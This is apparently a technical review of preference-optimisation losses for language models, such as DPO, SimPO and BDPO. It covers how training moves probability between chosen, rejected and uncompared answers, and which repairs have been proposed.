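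PRO nevertheless did better than DPO in the experiments. When the researchers tuned the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's human preference data, DPO's answers grew sharply longer during training and its win rate fell, while PRO's stayed steady. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model tuned on UltraFeedback, PRO-P scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, against 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, PRO-P scored 29.0% and DPO 19.2%.

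Guo and colleagues also varied the strength of the regulariser in a test where they labelled single answers as good or bad and then discarded 99% of the good ones. With a weak regulariser, the tuned model won 5.6% of its comparisons and produced repetitive, meaningless text. Making the regulariser seven times stronger raised the win rate to 57.2%.

The gap in DPO's loss probably isn't the only cause of drift. KTO scores answers separately and so should not have the same gap. In the same study, though, the model trained with KTO still gave answers that more than doubled in length during training, and its win rate fell by 6.6%.

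### Other losses with the same optimum

Bregman preference optimisation changes the loss without changing its target. Kim and colleagues define R = e^(−Δ), the model's predicted odds against the chosen answer, which should equal (1 − η)/η. For any strictly convex function h they construct the loss

h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R),

and prove that its expected value is lowest at the correct odds. DPO is one member of the family, while h(R) = (R − 1)² gives R² − 2/R plus a constant. Each member is therefore a strictly proper loss for the pair under the ordinary logistic link.

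The paper argues that matching these ratios identifies the policy uniquely. That is true if the comparisons connect all the answers. Otherwise, every loss in the family allows more than one optimal policy, as DPO does. The two optima in the four-answer example, for instance, have equal loss under every h.

The losses do differ in how hard they push on Δ. DPO's push weakens as the model becomes confident in the recorded winner. The paper's preferred loss, SBA, has a setting λ, and when λ is positive, its push eventually grows with confidence. The two push equally hard at Δ = 0, but at Δ = 4 with λ = 0.5, SBA pushes about 100 times as hard. With one label per pair, no opposing labels counter this push.

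In the experiments, SBA improved both the quality and the variety of answers. Kim and colleagues tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data, once with SBA and once with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare each version's answers with those annotators had preferred. SBA won 57.0% of its comparisons, and DPO won 48.5%. The entropy of the answers was 3.01 for SBA, 2.80 for DPO and 3.51 for the model before preference tuning. Applying SBA to SimPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 55.9%.

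SBA and DPO have the same optimum when labels are unlimited, so the differences between them must come from finite data, limited models and the path that training takes.

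## How one training step moves probability, and where it goes

Many policies are optimal for the same comparisons, so the one that training reaches depends on the steps it takes. Each optimiser step changes the network to lower the loss on one pair or a batch of pairs, and this also changes the probabilities of answers that nobody compared.

### One free logit per answer

The simplest policy to analyse has one adjustable number z(y), called a *logit*, for each answer. A *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities:

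π(y) = e^(z(y)) / Σ e^(z(y′)),

where the sum runs over all answers. The sum cancels in log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), which leaves z(y⁺) − z(y⁻). A gradient step on DPO's loss therefore raises the chosen answer's logit by some amount s, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount and leaves every other logit alone. The other probabilities still change, because the total must stay at one.

Suppose answers A, B, C and D start with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, an annotator prefers A to B, and s = 1:

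| Answer | Before | With the new logits, unscaled | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.100 | 0.272 | 0.318 |
| B (rejected) | 0.500 | 0.184 | 0.215 |
| C | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.351 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.117 |

The unscaled values add up to 0.856, and dividing by this total multiplies the probabilities of C and D by about 1.17. C gains three times as much as D because it started with three times as much. Both gain because B was much likelier than A. Answers outside the pair gain only when the rejected answer is more than e^s (here about 2.7) times as likely as the chosen one. If A had started at 0.5 and B at 0.1, C and D would have lost 44% of their probability.

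In this model, a training step can't lower the probability of the chosen answer, A. The step multiplies A's weight by e^s and every other weight by at most e^s, so the total grows by at most a factor of e^s and A's share can't shrink. The same holds for any number of steps on a single pair, and for any loss that pushes Δ upwards.

When a prompt has several pairs, a training step can lower the probability of a chosen answer. Suppose there is one label for A over B, one for C over B and two for C over D, and each label raises the chosen answer's logit by 1 and lowers the rejected answer's by 1. Before normalization, A's weight grows by a factor of e and C's by e³ ≈ 20, so A's probability drops from 0.10 to 0.04 even though A won its only comparison. Datasets often have just one pair for each prompt, which rules out this competition between pairs. But in a real network, different prompts share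 parameters, and so do the two answers in a pair, so an update for one can still affect the other.

### Gradient entanglement

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) shows the effect of shared parameters with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Training the network on images of a 4 also raises the probability of the label 4 for similar-looking images, such as those of a 9.

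For a language model, let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y), the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that answer's probability fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g(y⁺) − g(y⁻), so for any answer y,

change in log π(y) ≈ c · [g(y)·g(y⁺) − g(y)·g(y⁻)],

where c is positive. Each dot product measures how far a step that raises one answer also raises the other. An answer therefore gains if its gradient overlaps more with the chosen answer's than with the rejected one's.

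Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, apply this formula to the pair itself, writing g⁺ and g⁻ for the two gradients:

change in log π(y⁺) ≈ c (|g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻),

change in log π(y⁻) ≈ c (g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²).

Each answer's change depends on the other's gradient through the shared term g⁺·g⁻, an effect Yuan and colleagues call *gradient entanglement*. Subtracting the second line from the first gives c|g⁺ − g⁻|², which is never negative, so a small enough step never lowers Δ. The two probabilities may still move in the same direction. If |g⁺|² = 4, |g⁻|² = 9 and g⁺·g⁻ = 5, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by −c and the rejected one's by −4c. If the gradients' lengths are swapped, both log-probabilities rise. They often found that the rejected answer's gradient was longer, which makes both probabilities more likely to fall.

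*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. The prompt asks how long a printer that prints 17 pages a minute needs for 200 pages, and both answers correctly say 12 minutes in slightly different words. After DPO training, the chosen answer's log-probability fell from −14.3 to −121.5 and the rejected answer's fell from −43.4 to −443.2. The gap between them grew from 29 to 322, as the loss requires, but the chosen answer became about 10⁴⁷ times less likely than before.

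Choosing a different proper loss doesn't prevent this. DPO, IPO and the hinge in SLiC all move the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻ and differ only in step size, except that IPO reverses direction once Δ passes its target. Whether the loss is proper affects where Δ should stop, but not what happens to the chosen answer on the way there. SimPO changes the direction because it divides each answer's gradient by that answer's length. Yuan and colleagues calculate that this makes it easier to both raise the chosen answer's probability and lower the rejected one's when the two lengths differ greatly.

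The gradients of two answers can align because the answers share words. Suppose the chosen answer is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment". A training step pushes the word "sentiment" up in the chosen answer and down in the rejected one, each with a force equal to one minus the word's current probability. If that probability is 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2, so a network that treats the two contexts alike will make "sentiment" less likely in both. Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen answer loses probability at every shared word after the point of difference, assuming that those words were at least as likely after the chosen word as after the rejected one, so it loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

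They tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label the sentiment of short messages. Training made the chosen answer more likely when the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". The chosen answer became less likely when both answers continued with "sentiment", and its probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The overlap between the gradients increased in the same order. It was negative for the words "positive" and "negative", and close to its maximum for some of the words both answers shared.

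Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, tracked the quantity |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻ while training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It started positive and later turned negative, and the chosen answer's probability rose slowly, then fell. So the first step on a pair can raise the chosen answer's probability as intended, and later steps on the same pair can undo that increase.

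### How embeddings determine which tokens gain

The formula for gradient entanglement covers only the two labelled answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examines which other answers gain probability when the chosen one loses it. The paper introduces the term *likelihood displacement* for the chosen answer's loss of probability, and describes it as catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

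Yuan and colleagues start with answers of a single token. A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the *hidden embedding*, and has a vector W, the *unembedding*, for each token in its vocabulary. The token's logit is the dot product W·h. If training could change only the unembeddings, each token would have its own adjustable logit, as in the softmax example. For this case, the paper proves that the chosen answer gains probability, assuming the model starts with its probability spread evenly over some set of tokens.

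But the training step also moves h along W⁺ − W⁻, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to W_z·(W⁺ − W⁻). Logits rise for tokens where this dot product is positive, and the chosen token may not be one of them.

Suppose the unembedding vectors have two coordinates, with (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 1) for "Never". A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, 0), which is also the vector for "Yes". Moving the hidden state one unit in that direction changes the logits by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If the probabilities start at 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they end at about 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The preference loss has improved, because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But the probability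 that "No" lost has gone to "Yes", because "No" is less negative than "Never" and the step made less negative answers more likely relative to more negative ones.

Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with one token to show whether it agreed. They first trained the model for one pass on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

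| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
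| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Even a large shift in probability from "Yes" to "yes" does no harm. The harmful shifts occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues saw similar results with IPO, which fits the argument that using a different margin-based loss mostly changes the size of each step. Since each run used one prompt and one-token answers, neither shared endings nor competition between prompts can explain the falls in probability.

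For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every position matter as well. The researchers summarise them in a *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|².

This score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with embeddings in place of gradients. In the exact expression, each pair of positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients are mostly positive in practice and set them all to one, so computing the score takes one run of the model over the dataset.

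To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits between the answers (edit distance) and the overlap between their final hidden embeddings, did not predict the drops in probability. Edit distance ignores how the network represents a text, so its failure suggests that shared words matter only to the extent that the network represents their contexts similarly.

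### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for displacement in a realistic safety task, using two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and a set of unsafe requests called SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two replies to each request. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both replies were of the same kind, a reward model picked the winner.

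DPO on these pairs made the models refuse less often. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. The training had no competing goal, such as being helpful, that could explain the drop.

More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability that refusals lost went to compliant responses. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-adjusted CHES scores than mixed pairs. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered refusal rates, and so did training only on pairs with two non-refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores made refusals more common.

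This experiment gives stronger evidence than most about where the probability goes, because refusals are easy to tell from compliant replies. For ordinary conversations, Razin and colleagues say it is hard to describe which answers gain probability or whether they are worse. They suggest that displacement is often harmless there, given how well DPO usually works.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland attribute the lost probability to the downward push on the rejected answer. On its own, this push lowers the rejected answer's logit by s(1 − π(y⁻)) and raises every other answer's logit by s·π(y), so the most likely of those other answers get the largest increases.

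Take the same four answers as before, and apply only a downward push on D, with s = 1:

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down B instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.119 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.597 | 0.326 |
| C | 0.300 | 0.293 | 0.436 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.119 |

Pushing down the unlikely answer D also lowers A and C, and all the lost probability goes to B, the most likely answer. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. They prove that in simple softmax models, the most likely answer other than the one pushed down always gains. They also find that the other answers lose more if the distribution is already concentrated or if the rejected answer is very unlikely. Pushing down B has a milder effect, and all the other answers gain.

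DPO does little to protect against this. Its push weakens as Δ grows, but Δ measures change from the reference policy, so Δ starts at zero for every pair, however unlikely the rejected answer already is. When a dataset contains text by people or other models, both answers in a pair may be improbable under the model in training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that are already improbable. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes squeezing in terms of curvature, with downward pushes making the model's prediction errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

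Within a single softmax, the upward push on the chosen answer lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, which exactly cancels the side effect of the downward push on the rejected answer. This is why the logits of C and D didn't move in the first example. The same cancellation happens in a language model's output layer at the first token where two answers differ, because the text so far is identical. From the next token on, the contexts differ and the cancellation is only partial. Squeezing should therefore matter more for long answers than for single tokens. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that combining both pushes over many tokens is more complicated than the case their proof covers.

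In their experiments, none of the answers they tracked became more likely during DPO, not even answers similar to the chosen one. They conclude that the probability went to whatever the model was already most likely to write, which might explain why some models repeat phrases after preference tuning.

### Two theorems from 2025

According to a theorem by Jian and colleagues, if a DPO step lowers the chosen answer's probability, it also lowers the rejected answer's, and the lost probability goes mainly to the model's most likely other answer. The claim about the rejected answer is correct, since Δ can't shrink to first order. The claim about where the probability goes depends on an assumption in the proof that all answers except these three have almost no probability and have gradients unlike those of the chosen and rejected answers. Under that assumption, only the most likely other answer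 can receive the lost probability. The assumption may be reasonable for one-word replies, but for long answers nearly all the probability lies in texts that are individually very unlikely.

A corollary in the same paper states that the change in the chosen answer's probability, counting a fall as negative, is never less than the change in the rejected answer's. This is true of log-probabilities but not of probabilities. In the example with "No" and "Never", the chosen token's probability fell by 0.32 and the rejected token's by only 0.04. The proof uses an inequality that reverses when the two gradients have a positive dot product, which is exactly the condition under which the chosen answer's probability may fall.

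The researchers tested the theorem with the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 replies from the small Qwen2.5 model and used the five most likely correct replies as chosen answers and five incorrect ones as rejected answers, leaving out the model's single most likely reply. DPO raised the probability of the chosen replies and lowered that of the rejected ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the reply they had left out. This shows that the most likely reply can gain probability even when it isn't in any comparison. The experiment didn't report the probabilities of the other replies left out of the comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the most likely reply gained more than they did.

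According to a theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025), an answer's probability rises after a training step if it wins more of its comparisons than the model predicts and falls if it wins fewer. An answer that appears in no comparison keeps its probability. The change is proportional to the gap between the actual and predicted win rates. For a single pair, this gap is η − σ(Δ), the quantity that makes DPO's loss proper.

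In a softmax with free logits, the theorem is right about the logits but wrong about the probabilities. In the first example, C's probability rose from 0.30 to 0.35 even though C didn't appear in any comparison. The proof calculates each answer's change from that answer's own gradient and leaves out the overlap with other answers and the requirement that probabilities add up to one.

The same paper also reports an experiment in which the overlap is present. For each of 64 prompts, Kim, Bai and colleagues collected a chosen answer, a rejected one, a paraphrase of the chosen one and an independently written answer. A single step on one pair made the chosen answer and its paraphrase more likely and the rejected answer less likely, but barely changed the probability of the independent answer. When they took one step on all the pairs together, many chosen answers became less likely. They attribute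 this interference between pairs from different prompts to similarities in meaning.

### Which experiments separate the predictions

The accounts disagree about who receives the probability and about whether a chosen answer can fall when training uses only one pair:

| Account | Uncompared answers that gain | Can the chosen answer fall on one pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Free logits | all, by the same factor, if the rejected answer was likely enough | no |
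| Embedding geometry | those whose vectors point from the rejected answer towards the chosen one | yes |
| Squeezing | the current favourite | yes, unless it is the favourite |
| Mass-shift theorem | the current favourite | yes |
| Sampling-quality theorem | none | no, if the model underestimates its win rate |

The single-token runs are the clearest test. The chosen token began with an average probability between 0.65 and 0.99, so it was usually the most likely token, yet its probability still fell. A change in the hidden embedding can produce that result, but free logits and squeezing cannot. The runs are weaker evidence about where the probability went, because a token such as "Yes" may have been the second most likely reply from the start. They also don't rule out squeezing in longer answers, where its side effects no longer cancel.

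The paraphrases provide a second, less informative test. A paraphrase of the chosen answer should have nearly the same gradient as the chosen answer, so their probabilities should rise and fall together. Both rose in the one-step experiment of Kim, Bai and colleagues. In the longer runs of Ren and Sutherland, the chosen answer and the similar answers all fell. Both results fit an explanation based on overlapping gradients. The one-step experiment is still evidence against free logits, under which the probabilities of the paraphrase and the independent answer would have changed by the same factor.

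None of these experiments varied an answer's probability separately from the direction of its embedding. A better experiment would compare an unlikely answer whose embedding lies in the favoured direction with a likely answer whose embedding doesn't.

Another way to test squeezing is to change how likely the rejected answer is. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training procedure that makes the rejected answers more probable before DPO begins. The other answers then lost probability more slowly, as squeezing predicts. The paper also suggests that squeezing is weaker when the model writes its own training answers, because those are already likely. But the models in the refusal experiment had written both answers in every pair, and Llama's refusal rate still fell by more than half.

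## Measurements of lost and misplaced probability in training runs

Researchers measure how much probability a chosen answer loses over a whole training run by plotting the log-probabilities of the labelled answers at intervals. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 100 passes through 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell, with those of the rejected answers falling faster.

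They also plotted log(π(y⁺) + π(y⁻)), the logarithm of the summed probability of the preferred and rejected answers. It declined gradually, so they infer that DPO moves probability to out-of-distribution answers, meaning ones unlike those in the preference data.

### What the summed probability measures

The sum of the two probabilities adds little to the two separate curves. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −110, the logarithm of the sum is −99.99995, so its curve follows the more likely answer. The sum is also tiny, at about e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so even if both answers fell to zero probability, the rest would not gain noticeably. The output a user sees depends on how the model divides probability among texts that nobody labelled, which the sum doesn't measure.

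A fall in a response's probability also doesn't have to be harmful. If a model used to write "The answer is 12 minutes" 60% of the time and now writes it 3% of the time, the log-probability of that string has fallen by about 3 nats. The user loses nothing if the model now writes "It takes 12 minutes" instead. Cho and colleagues argue that similar answers probably lose probability too, which is plausible given how much of the network those answers share, but their curve doesn't test this.

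Researchers can find out where the lost probability went either by scoring other texts, such as paraphrases and unrelated sentences, or by sampling from the model and reading the results. Cho and colleagues print one sample per method, in reply to a question asking for X if X² + 3 = 12. The DPO model repeated the same equation over and over. Its average KL divergence from the reference policy had reached 372.

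The sample shows that this model had broken down, but the run deliberately used extreme settings. Its learning rate was 50 to 100 times higher than in the paper's main experiments, which lasted at most three epochs.

### Scoring paraphrases and unrelated text

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's human preference data for five epochs. Under DPO, the average log-probability fell by 11.90 for chosen answers and by 26.35 for rejected ones, but rose by 5.85 for the model's own most likely output.

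They describe three problems in this run. The probabilities of both labelled answers drift down, probability concentrates on what the model already favoured (the squeezing effect), and the probabilities of already unlikely answers fall furthest.

DPO lowered the log-probability of the unrelated texts by 27.55 nats on average, making them roughly a trillion times less likely. These texts included sentences on other subjects and scrambled word sequences, which are clearly out-of-distribution, so DPO didn't push the model towards arbitrary text in this run. Under the paper's protocol, the average for chosen answers also includes paraphrases and reformatted versions, so paraphrases as a group don't seem to have gained the missing probability either, though a few of them could have gained some.

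Mouiche and Bahi repeated the measurement with other losses. Cal-DPO adds a target for each answer's log-ratio to the reference. Gate-DPO, their own method, weakens the push on a rejected answer once it has become improbable, while DPO-Shift weakens that push for every pair. The last column gives the growth in the gap between the two answers, and the other figures are changes in log-probability from the reference policy.

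| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 | 14.45 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 | 14.81 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 | 8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 | 7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 | 8.48 |

IPO and Gate-DPO widened the average gap between chosen and rejected answers by exactly the same amount. But the chosen answers lost probability under IPO and gained it under Gate-DPO, and the probability of unrelated text fell more than five times as far under IPO. One would expect such differences if the comparisons constrain only the gap and do not determine the rest of the distribution.

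The effect varies widely between models. On the same data, chosen answers lost 6.24 nats with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 and only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B. But LLaMA-7B had hardly learned the preferences. Its gap grew by 0.82, which at β = 0.1 corresponds to a forecast of about 0.52 that the chosen answer wins. Pythia's gap of 14.45 corresponds to 0.81. Comparing displacement between models would be fairer at equal gaps.

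The measurements are also noisy. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers by 4.84 nats in the paper's tests of its threshold setting, compared with 11.90 nats in the other measurement, which used the same Pythia model, data and training budget.

### The dispute over out-of-distribution answers

The claim that DPO favours out-of-distribution answers goes back to *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, a 2024 paper by Shusheng Xu and colleagues. (PPO is the usual algorithm for the reinforcement-learning approach.) According to Cho and colleagues, the paper attributes the problem to DPO never sampling from the model during training. A policy that drifts towards a strange answer is not corrected, because that answer is not in the training data.

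Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, dispute part of this. They say Shusheng Xu and colleagues claimed that DPO may give positive probability to an answer that had none under the reference policy, and they prove that it can't. In a softmax, each training step changes an answer's probability by an amount proportional to that probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero.

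Both sides can be right, because the original claim is about which policies the loss permits and the theorem is about which ones training can reach. The theorem also barely constrains a language model, because a softmax never outputs exactly zero and an answer that starts at 10⁻³⁰ can still grow. The proof assumes that raising one answer's logit doesn't change the others, which excludes the overlap between gradients that moves probability in real networks.

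A second theorem compares DPO with "balanced" losses, whose derivatives with respect to the two answers' probabilities cancel out on average. Ma and colleagues conclude that DPO often overestimates out-of-distribution answers less than a balanced loss does. The result requires the model's current ranking of answers to be independent of people's ranking, which might be true of an untrained model but stops being true once training begins to work.

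Even under that assumption, the theorem doesn't clear DPO. Their formula changes the probability p of an uncompared answer by an amount proportional to

−p · Σ wⱼ pⱼ,

where the sum runs over the labelled answers and wⱼ is answer j's true number of expected wins minus the number the model predicts. If the two rankings are independent, the model on average predicts too many wins for the answers it finds likely. The sum is then negative, and every uncompared answer gains. DPO raises these answers less than a balanced loss would, but it still raises them.

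Ma and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 prompts and 20 possible answers to each, and varied the share of answers hidden from training. DPO's average reward was 4.28 with none hidden, 3.98 with 20% hidden and 4.71 with 40% hidden. They saw no obvious out-of-distribution problem and suggest that the earlier result came from an extreme design, in which one answer per prompt was good and the rest were equally bad. Reward measures this problem only indirectly, because a hidden answer that gains probability may be a good one.

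The same paper's introduction says the opposite, that DPO's heavier push on rejected answers "intuitively leads to the overestimation of OOD responses", and it lists less overestimation as a benefit of the proposed remedy.

Ma and colleagues point out that the separate reward model in the original toy experiment also overestimated unseen answers, and that reinforcement learning had an advantage only when the policy was trained against that reward model. This observation fits both positions. The benefit comes from a penalty on the texts the policy actually writes.

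### Training without a reference policy

SimPO has no reference policy to supply such a penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* derives its basic form, before length normalisation and the target margin, from the objective

E[r(y)] + α · entropy of π.

For a finite set of texts, the entropy of a policy equals a constant minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution. The objective is therefore the usual KL-penalised one, with the uniform distribution as the reference policy.

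The experiments used this objective online, with a reward model scoring new answers that the model generated during training. They did not use the SimPO loss itself. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with a KL penalty works well, all three sizes overoptimised, meaning that the learned reward became a poor guide to the quality of the summaries.

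At a tenth of that rate, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well without the entropy term. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised at all six strengths of the entropy term and never beat its starting point, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Each setting had only one run, so the odd result for the 2.8-billion-parameter model may be partly due to chance.

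The explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference, which pulls it back. The entropy term has no such reference and gives a larger reward as the sampled answers become less likely. Reversing its sign, so that training penalised entropy, prevented the collapse in the 1-billion-parameter model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

The paper also tested the real SimPO loss offline, on the smallest model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the log-probabilities dropped drastically with every target margin, including zero, and larger margins made them drop further. SimPO performed much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. A low learning rate thus partly made up for the missing reference policy by keeping the model near its starting point.

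### Repairs as tests of the diagnosis

If chosen answers fall because training pushes too hard on rejected ones, a weaker push should let them recover. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor f slightly below 1. They prove that, to first order, one step then changes the chosen answer's log-probability, relative to a DPO step, by an amount proportional to

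(1 − f) · g⁺·g⁻,

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the two answers' gradients. The chosen answer benefits whenever the gradients overlap. On UltraFeedback, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the overlap was positive for 71.4% of pairs. The price is a smaller gap. For 81.7% of pairs, the weaker push also slowed the separation of the two answers.

A small change in f has a large effect on perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. On held-out chosen answers, perplexity was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift with f = 0.95. A typical token therefore had a probability of about 0.05 under DPO and 0.22 under DPO-Shift.

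The reason is that DPO is the boundary case, f = 1. An equal change t in both log-ratios does not change DPO's loss, but with the factor f it changes the quantity inside σ by β(1 − f)t. The loss therefore falls when both answers gain probability if f is below 1, and when both lose it if f is above 1. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, the model soon produced unreadable text.

On Pythia-410M, however, DPO-Shift hardly helped, as the table from Mouiche and Bahi shows. Their gate is more selective. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by

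g = σ(50(s − 0.10)),

where s is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. The factor is near 1 for a likely answer, one half at s = 0.10 and below 1% when s is close to zero. That this removed the fall in chosen answers supports the squeezing account, in which pushing down improbable answers does the damage. It isn't a clean test, because a gate that nearly closes also turns the loss into one that mostly raises the chosen answer.

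Cho and colleagues' Bounded DPO (BDPO) replaces the rejected answer's probability π(y⁻) in the loss with the mixture λπ(y⁻) + (1 − λ)π₀(y⁻), so pushing π(y⁻) towards zero can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. They prove that if the loss on a single pair never rises during training, the chosen answer keeps at least a share 1 − λ of its original probability. With λ = 0.5, its log-probability can fall by at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The guarantee doesn't cover pairs whose loss rises while the average loss over the dataset falls.

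The most direct fix is to add −α log π(y⁺) to DPO's loss. Cho and colleagues trace this term to three works from 2024, including the Nemotron-4 340B technical report, and say it is meant to keep DPO from reducing the probability of chosen answers. They object that it outweighs DPO's own loss. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the gradient with respect to log π(y⁺) is initially 0.05 in magnitude from DPO and 1 from the added term, and DPO's share shrinks as the gap between chosen and rejected answers grows. In their 100-epoch run, the term raised the probability of the chosen answers, but the model ended almost as far from the reference as with DPO alone, at a KL divergence of 347. Its sampled answer to the equation was a string of repeated fractions.

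Researchers designed the likelihood term, BDPO and DPO-Shift to keep the chosen answer likely, but all three have an odd effect on the answers nobody compared. Take again the prompt with four answers, reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 80% of annotators preferring A to B. Solving for the best policy with β = 1 gives the following:

| Loss | A | B | C and D | Forecast for A over B |
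|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.78 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.74 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |

Unlike DPO's loss, each of these losses falls as the total probability of A and B rises, so the optimum gives C and D zero probability, even though annotators never saw them. This happens because the likelihood term rewards only texts that have won a comparison. With long answers, training stops far short of this optimum, but the loss still pushes the model toward it. A penalty computed on texts from the reference policy, as in pessimistic DPO, protects the probability of C and D.

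Cal-DPO avoids the extreme because it sets a finite target for each answer. As Mouiche and Bahi write the loss, it adds squared errors that pull the chosen answer's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected answer's towards −1/(2β). "Calibration" in the name refers to these reward targets, not to agreement between forecasts and frequencies. Still, when annotators disagree, the squared terms alone are lowest when the first answer's log-ratio is (2η − 1)/(2β) and the second's is the negative of that, so η can be calculated from either one. In the four-answer example, the full loss leaves C and D with 22%. Read through σ, its forecast for A over B is 0.67, because the squared terms and DPO's own term have different link functions.

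### Whether a likelier chosen answer means better outputs

*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines several of these ideas without a reference policy. Its loss has a likelihood term for the chosen answer, a penalty when tokens of the rejected answer become too improbable, and a preference term that switches off once the gap in average log-probability reaches 1.5. The table compares repairs with DPO on benchmarks, where higher scores are better. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

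| Repair and model | Benchmark | DPO | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval | 25.25 | 25.95 |
| Likelihood term, Qwen2.5 0.5B | GSM8K | 27.45 | 26.91 |
| BDPO, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval | 25.25 | 27.15 |
| BDPO, Qwen2.5 0.5B | GSM8K | 27.45 | 29.95 |
| BDPO, Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 72.73 | 74.28 |
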